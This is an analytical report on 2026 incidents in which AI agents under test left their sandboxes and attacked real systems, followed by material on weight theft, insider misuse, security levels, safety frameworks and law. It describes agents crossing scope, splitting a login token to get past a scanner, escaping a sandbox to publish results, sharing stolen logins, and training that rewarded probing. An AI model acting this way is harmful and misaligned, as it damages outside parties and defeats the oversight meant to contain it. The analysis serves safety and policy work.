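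This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's hundredfold drop, since a system prompt comes at the start of a run that may last hundreds of steps. Perhaps a rule works better when the model reads it before settling on a plan. Anthropic inserted its reminder after the model was already committed to a course of action, and suspects that the model's earlier activity gave it a kind of momentum. Neither company has published an experiment that would settle this by placing the same rule at the start of some runs and in the middle of otherwise identical ones.

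Misconfigured prompts only partly explain why agents overreached in AISI's case. Some prompts led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope, but AISI found that agents also overreached in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

### Hard tasks, long runs and orders to attack

The clearest evidence about the task comes from ExploitGym. No OpenAI model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Taking the two groups' sizes into account, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

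(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but the difference may not matter much to an agent that has tried everything it knows. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason, and it had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer. During a long run on an unsolvable task, a persistent model can only look for another way.

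Anthropic tested this in something close to a controlled experiment, by rerunning an incident in which its internal research model had looked for new targets after its own target shut down. In the reruns, the model was told that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When the rerun began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases. A way to quit would probably have prevented the incident if the model had taken it early.

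Instructions to attack make models more likely to overreach, but obstacles seem to matter more than the offensive wording of the task. Anthropic argues that hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. But models also overreach when nobody has asked them to hack. In simulated software, data and server-maintenance jobs that they could finish only by testing or crossing the sandbox boundary, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. OpenAI's first message board likewise began during ordinary work, when agents could not get files they needed.

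In the last set of figures, all four models faced blocked tasks but one never tried to break out, which also limits how much the task can explain.

### What the models tended to do

Over the summer, Anthropic increasingly attributed its incidents to the models. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. On 31 August, it blamed both operational security and two faults in the models. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

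The two faults are biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm. To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the pieces of output from the incident one at a time. The copies recognised 79% of them as signs of a real system. While working on the task during the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

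Anthropic then restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious package, and edited the preceding output. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, as it did without the edits. It dropped its original plan only when Anthropic added an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of those reruns.

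Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It identified the company as real but treated access as permitted. Its rate of contact with the real system was 67% with a record showing that the business was years old, against 69% without one. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A clear statement of scope might have been enough for this model.

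In reruns and edited transcripts, the model starts with a history of misbehaviour, so Anthropic also built fresh simulations in which the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the stated scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's output also correctly described at least some of what it was attacking as fake. The difference between the models is more informative than any of the three percentages.

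AISI's October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found a much wider spread. It put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. All eight ran without classifiers, so the missing safeguard can't explain the differences between them.

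A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The newer Anthropic models mainly cited harm or scope, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might have been more careful with real ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

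Järviniemi and colleagues also reran the July incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. In long runs, the harness periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. The model then usually agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every rerun when left to continue its task. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way frequently attacked after similar edits, although they too said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

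Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), released alongside this study, examined what the same nine runs of Mythos 5 reveal about the model's alignment. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, citing the fake identities. AISI (2026) accepted that alignment failures had contributed to the incident, but held that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

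Some of these tendencies came from training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model, because they sometimes earned a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the page had no setting for it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The model received a reward in cases like this.

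Anthropic's experiments support the same conclusion. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks where it could cheat attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. It released the version trained without those exercises, which its staff found more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, a copy trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

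A missing safeguard and a bad tendency are not entirely distinct, because safety training is also a safeguard. Mythos 5 had less safety training than it could have had, both in the tests and in the version that customers used.

### Helpful-only models, and failures in ordinary use

The incidents provide little evidence about what happens when a developer removes safety training altogether, because Anthropic's models kept theirs and no other model involved is known to have been helpful-only. Anthropic and AISI also did not include a helpful-only model in their replications.

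It isn't obvious what such a replication would find. Refusing a harmful request and keeping to the scope of a legitimate one are different behaviours, and a developer might remove the first without much affecting the second. But Opus 4.7 stopped when it read that access was forbidden, and the internal research model stopped, at least once, when it recognised a real company. If this restraint comes from the same training as refusals, a helpful-only model would be more dangerous in an open environment than anything in the 2026 record. Testers have to plan for that possibility without an estimate of how much risk it adds.

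However, models have also escaped their limits outside capability tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, the one that disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access to it. In one exercise, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The public instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work.

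On another occasion, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after spotting a login token in its code. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, openly stating that this was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI had a sandbox, a scanner and an approval system in place, and the model got around them. These failures are evidence against the idea that restoring safeguards makes a run safe, at least when the safeguards judge one action at a time. OpenAI paused access and added, among other things, a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after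 restoring access.

Customers may also use a model without all its filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation, for defensive work, without the classifiers built into Fable 5. AISI said in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. If that remains true, missing classifiers alone are far from enough to cause an incident, and their combination with blocked tasks and very long runs is a more important cause.

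### Rates per run

The share of runs that went wrong differs widely between the published counts. Anthropic's July search found six affected runs in 141,006, or 4.3 in 100,000. AISI found ten in 122, or 8.2%, a rate about 1,900 times as high.

Most of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic searched past hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, whether or not the model did. AISI counted the runs of a single exercise in which every agent had open internet access. AISI also included any action outside the scope of the test, while the six runs Anthropic counted all involved unauthorised access to real systems. More than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5, and without that model AISI's count falls to one in 79.

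A wider search can make the same events look much rarer. Anthropic's later search found seven affected runs in about 481 million transcripts, or 1.5 in 100 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. AISI had searched about 40,000 of its own older transcripts by early August. If it found nothing else in them, its ten runs would be a rate of about 25 in 100,000.

It helps to split the rate into two parts:

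rate of breaches = share of runs with a way out × chance that the model misuses it

AISI's 8.2% is close to a measure of the second part, because all its agents had a way out. Anthropic's figure of 4.3 breaches per 100,000 runs combines both parts. If its models had misused an open connection as often as AISI's did, about one run in 1,900 would have had a way out. This number is only illustrative, but it shows that the overall rate can be low even if the chance of a breach is high once an environment is open.

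Even the low rate adds up. If each run has a chance p of a breach, and the runs are independent, then over n runs:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.000043, the chance of at least one breach is about 35% over 10,000 runs and almost 99% over 100,000. These numbers of runs are realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its hacking tests.

The runs are not independent, however. One configuration error can break containment in every run that uses the same environment. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company for the same reason. The model found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. In AISI's test, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had created. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents shared tools and stolen logins.

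When breaches cluster like this, a given batch is less likely to have one than the formula implies, but a breach that does occur involves more runs. Counting Anthropic's six runs as three separate events halves p and lowers the chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs from 35% to about 19%. Each event then involves two runs on average, and a single event at OpenAI involved about 700. Repeating one exercise 10,000 times may therefore carry almost no risk if the environment is sealed, but many of the runs may fail together if it is left open.

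## Theft, insider misuse and access by mistake

The incidents of 2026 began with a model's actions, but people can also do harm with a safeguard-reduced model, even if the model behaves well on its own. Someone might steal it, misuse access they were properly given, or get access because the developer made a mistake.

Laboratories distinguish biosafety, which means preventing accidents such as a researcher's infection or a leak, from biosecurity, which means preventing people from stealing a microbe, misusing it or releasing it on purpose. Only biosecurity measures have to withstand someone who studies them and looks for a way around them. AI agents blur this distinction because, unlike microbes, they can look for gaps as a thief would.

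### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want a model's weights above all. Training a leading model takes vast amounts of computing power and data. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and it may be possible to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of running such a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

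Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the classifiers and account monitoring, which run on the developer's computers. In September, Anthropic (2026) described groups it had observed abusing its models over the previous nine months, which it could do because they were using its service. Theft is also hard to reverse, and as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out, withdrawing a model can end misuse by customers, but its stored weights can still be stolen.

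Stolen weights of any version are therefore far more useful to an attacker than a login to the deployed model. But a stolen helpful-only model is probably not much more useful than a stolen copy of the released one. They differ mainly in safety training, and Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama 3 models with very little retraining. A helpful-only copy would spare a thief that retraining, which takes more computing power than running a leading model and, if done carelessly, might damage abilities that multiple-choice tests don't measure.

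Missing safeguards matter much more when someone gets access to a model without its weights, for example with a stolen API key (a code that lets software use a model). That person can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so a key to a helpful-only version is far more useful to them than a key to the released one. The key could also help them copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and makes the other model better at high-risk tasks. Transcripts from a helpful-only model would include answers that the released version withholds.

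Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger security for internal models that pose more risk than the developer's best public model, which may include helpful-only versions. If a helpful-only version has the same abilities as the public model, the extra security would do little against theft, because a thief could steal the less protected public model's weights and retrain them to be helpful-only. Extra security makes more sense for models with greater abilities, such as one given extra biology training to find out how dangerous it could become. The paper also recommends that developers keep an inventory of all internal versions. This is useful either way, because each version is another copy to guard, and RAND lists less secure copies as one way to get around otherwise good security.

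### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class. Each class has a matching security level, and RAND placed each defence in the lowest level where attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Every level also includes the defences of the levels below it.

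| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
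| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

Limits on the rate of outgoing data slow the theft of a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes. At a hypothetical cap of 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes would take about 56 hours, which gives the developer time to notice the theft.

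The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements.

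Developers don't usually say which RAND level they meet, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Attack Surface AI estimates that the leading companies are at roughly SL3. Anthropic uses its own scale, and says its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks. It adds that no leading developer currently meets the higher standard needed to stop those attackers.

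ASL-3 therefore resembles SL3 against outsiders but requires less protection against insiders. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats ASL-3 had to cover. It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), they call for keeping the risk from theft low even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

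Other companies' plans are looser. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety commitments, found that an earlier Google DeepMind policy only recommended SL4 for the point at which AI research hardly needs humans. OpenAI's policy requires extra security during development for any model the company rates "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra that rating. Attack Surface AI, writing before Astra's release, found the details of this extra security vague or missing.

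### Insiders

Outside evaluators, some of the developer's staff and, at times, vendors' contractors can use a safeguard-reduced model. Anthropic checks each user's permission individually and protects models with two-party controls, so no one can open access alone. These controls limit who can use a model, but an authorised person can still ask it for something harmful.

Anthropic records most internal use, but its automated monitors read only part of it. Mowshowitz quotes the sampling rates from the August report. One monitor reads 25% of the exchanges in which common coding agents might do something consequential, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If an employee spread a project over n requests of the second kind, and sampling were independent, then:

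chance that the monitor reads at least one = 1 − 0.998ⁿ

This gives 18% for 100 requests and 86% for 1,000. The monitor may still miss misuse in a request it reads. Anthropic designed the monitors mainly to catch a model that deceives its user, sabotages a task or weakens the company's security. An employee who asks for something harmful and gets it might not trigger them, because the model did what its user wanted. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff as well as models, but has not finished doing so.

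METR warned in January 2025 that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological reasons. It argued that society probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use such a system. A large illegal project has usually needed many people, any of whom could refuse to take part or report it. A helpful-only model could weaken that check by doing some of their work without refusing.

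The power this gives insiders depends on how far their model is ahead of what everyone else can use. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz estimates that it leads by only about a month of progress on the company's capability index, although it diagnosed 62.8% of a set of past research problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A month's lead is unlikely to let a small group overpower anyone. But insiders have a larger advantage in areas such as hacking and biology, where filters restrict the public model, and their lead could grow if AI speeds up the developer's research.

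### Access by mistake

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that members of a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced it would give the model to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

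Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

Anthropic's August report probably describes the same episode, since the month, the model and the route through vendors all match. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which cut off the access within 90 minutes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model had no blocking classifiers for biology during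 those two weeks. Nobody took weights or customer data.

The filters were missing because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the biology classifiers for all traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors. The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and in that time about 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges without the classifiers. The same setting stopped Anthropic from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so it also hid evidence of misuse.

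Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search what people had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Although this is reassuring, Anthropic had left its vendors to vet the people with access, and accepts that many vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated person seeking a biological weapon. It also thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

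Staff can also remove safeguards by accident. In another case from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted many other jobs, and the company discovered the agents only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it wasn't logging the employee's AI use.

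The company now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping those checks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it was also building controls into its internal model service to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The employee wasn't trying to bypass the protections, so a rule against bypassing them would not have helped. A safer design applies the protections by default and requires testers to request each exception.

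### The anthrax letters and personnel vetting

Biologists learned about the risk from insiders through a crime in September and October 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute, had sent the letters alone. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so the case against him also rests on other evidence.

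If the FBI was right, better locks would not have stopped him, because his job gave him access to anthrax. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 therefore regulated people as well as buildings. They barred certain groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from handling listed dangerous microbes and toxins, and required the FBI to check everyone with access. For the most dangerous agents, later rules also required laboratories to assess each person's suitability both before and after they started work.

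Continuing assessment matters because a database check shows only what is already on record. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed Ivins's medical records and concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it.

Vetting also suits AI developers because an inventory check may not reveal a theft. Someone can grow a large stock of microbes from a tiny sample, and can copy model weights without removing the original. But the laboratory rules assume a fairly small group of people whose colleagues know them. No developer could assess 50,000 contractors that closely. A developer could instead limit access to safeguard-reduced models to the few contractors whose work needs it, and vet those few thoroughly.

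### Where safety and security conflict

Many precautions work against both accidents and crimes. Anthropic's computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, which hinders both a thief copying weights and an agent trying to get online. If a second person must approve an action, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and the second person may catch an honest mistake. Good logs help investigators whether an employee, an outsider or a model caused the incident.

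The two aims conflict over how much information to share. A sign on a laboratory door that names the microbe inside warns emergency crews, but also helps a thief find it. Similarly, Anthropic leaves the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of its public report, and redacts its caveats on six of the ten controls that protect its weights. This keeps the details from attackers, but also from other developers who could check their own systems for the same faults. A Claude model that reviewed the August report objected to removing one incident entirely, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Sharing full details privately with other developers would ease the conflict, though each extra recipient would increase the risk of a leak.

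They also conflict over where to run a test. A sandbox with no outside connection needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. If the weights stay in the developer's data centre, the sandbox needs a connection to them, and an agent might exploit it. Anthropic asks its partners to choose the second arrangement, allow only that connection, and keep the access keys outside the sandbox. This seems the better choice for a model worth stealing, because testers can watch a single connection more easily than a developer can guard weights in several organisations' buildings.

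Limits on access can also cause problems in an emergency. Laboratory doors, for example, have to keep intruders out without trapping staff inside. Developers can separate permission to query a helpful-only model, which very few people need, from permission to shut it down, which anyone on call should have.

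## What laws and company policies require before release

Hardly any published rules cover the environment in which a developer tests a model. The leading developers have safety frameworks that set out how they will assess and limit the most severe risks from their models, and lawmakers have drawn on these frameworks. Some of the resulting duties begin before release, but they mainly concern theft of the weights, misuse by customers and a company's own everyday use of its models. Whether a rule would have helped in 2026 depends on when its duties start, whether they cover a model with safeguards removed, and whether they set any requirement for the sandbox.

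### Anthropic's policy and its AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company said were loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the leading models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

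Anthropic at first used "AI Safety Level" (ASL) to mean either a class of model or the safeguards for that class. Biologists have separate terms for these, "risk group" for the organism and "biosafety level" for the precautions. In October 2024, Anthropic began to use "capability threshold" for what a model can do and "ASL" only for a set of safeguards. ASL-3 then had two parts, a security standard that protects the model's weights from theft and a deployment standard that limits misuse by users.

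Both standards borrow from biology, but neither has an equivalent of the laboratory bench, where someone handles the hazard with its restrictions off.

The 2024 version came close to a rule for runs with reduced safeguards. Models on general release had to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards, but for internal use, safety testing and trusted users, Anthropic required access controls and monitoring instead. In its plans from the same month, Anthropic said it would compensate for weaker safeguards by vetting outside partners for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Vetting makes sense as protection against dishonest users, but it does little about a model that attacks outsiders while an honest tester is running it.

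Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 uses ASLs only to describe existing protections, because the company had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but otherwise relies largely on public Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months.

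Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model. They must also cover any internally deployed model that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports have covered, either from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from automating research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

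Anthropic must therefore analyse and publish before release, but the policy sets no requirements for a test's sandbox, network or monitoring. Many test runs would also fall outside the reports' scope, since a checkpoint that testers use for a week may never count as internally deployed. The internal research model in the July disclosure might not have been covered either, because Anthropic considered it only about as capable as Mythos 5.

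The policy's recommendations for the whole industry come closer to addressing the problem. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even insiders with the most access could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces", a description that fits a helpful-only model. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't, and the passage is again about people misusing the tools.

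### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its requirements on a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the news site The Decoder, models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

OpenAI's Critical level triggers safeguards during development, which seems to answer the complaint that duties start too late. But no model had that rating in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first gave the rating in September, to Astra.

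Any duty that depends on a capability threshold may begin only after the riskiest test, because a developer finds out whether a model has crossed the threshold by testing it, often with its safeguards off. Acting on early signs reduces this problem. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

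OpenAI's framework also addresses misaligned behaviour during internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes this but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objects that the framework does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI writes Safeguards Reports on how well its protections work, but it introduced them to guide deployment decisions, and a developer makes no such decision when it starts a test.

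Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about where the company's duties end. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further measures. When a model reaches such a level for cyberattacks, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company must judge that its deployment safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, but "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that greatly accelerate AI research, the duty also covers high-risk internal deployment, but not further development.

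Under these terms, Google DeepMind could run thousands of hacking tests on a model with dangerous hacking abilities without any deployment safeguards, as long as the tests count as development. The company would still need to protect the model's weights. The framework's examples of security measures include sandboxing untrusted inputs, but this protects the company from the inputs and does not require containing a model under test.

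Google DeepMind may also skip its full capability assessment before giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. Some such exemption is unavoidable, because outside testers can't help assess a model if they can't use it until the assessment is over. But the framework sets no conditions on the environment in which those testers run the model.

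Google DeepMind's framework is most relevant here for a lower threshold it added for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its setting and get around basic oversight, well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The agents that built OpenAI's message board seem to fit much of this description. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal deployments, and adds safeguards such as monitoring of the model's reasoning if the risk is unacceptable. If Google DeepMind treated capability tests as high-risk internal deployments, its framework could cover them without a new threshold.

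### How the frameworks score on containment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

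Scores for containment measures varied more than those for any other kind of precaution. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, because it described its security in detail, including its encryption standards, and explained how it decides whether the measures are sufficient. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver 0%. Anthropic lost marks because it described its ASL-3 measures only as outcomes, although it described its ASL-2 measures in detail.

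But Stelling and colleagues use "containment" to mean information security, which prevents people from stealing a model and prevents the model from copying itself out. Amazon's 74% therefore doesn't show that its test environments are sealed. The criteria adapt established practice in risk management but don't mention test environments, which suggests that independent researchers, like companies, were thinking mainly about theft and misuse.

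The companies scored lower on evidence that their measures work. Amazon scored 50% for showing that its containment measures are sufficient, because it checks some of them with formal methods, or mathematical proofs of how a system behaves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantial outside verification, and each scored 25% for it. The median score for assurance against loss of control was 6%.

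These scores involve judgement and measure what companies have published, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. They also predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but neither update added rules for test environments.

### California, New York and the European Union

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in all three places. This makes the laws easier for developers to follow, but a subject missing from the frameworks can easily be missing from the laws too.

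California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they review their safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these internal risks, and must separately report serious incidents.

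The law therefore covers more than the release of a model, and it still applies when a model's safeguards are off. But it is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The dangers it lists include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The intrusion into Hugging Face was an attack of that kind, but nobody has reported harm from it close to those thresholds.

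Tests by outsiders are harder to classify. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. Such a test isn't clearly internal use either, since it may run on the third party's computers, as Anthropic's did in the environments that Irregular built. The required framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, but the law sets no standard for sandboxes. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer is also less likely to be fined over its tests if its framework promises little about them.

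New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. Like that law, the amended act relies on published frameworks that cover internal use. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office might eventually look more closely at how they run tests.

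The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to evaluate and secure them and to reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from development. However, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. That exception is meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not obviously cover a test that accidentally escapes its sandbox. It is debatable how the exclusion fits with the duty to reduce development risks when the provider later sells the model. The act probably has no effect on a model that a company never intends to sell, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

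Providers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both the code and California's law. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework and assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

Unusually, the code directly mentions models with reduced safeguards. It provides for giving evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, so that tests do not underestimate what the model can do. In effect, it encourages test runs that are risky because the model has fewer safeguards. Its security measures include sandboxes, but their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying out its own weights. OpenAI's agents did their damage without copying out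 their weights, so a sandbox could serve that purpose and still fail as OpenAI's did.

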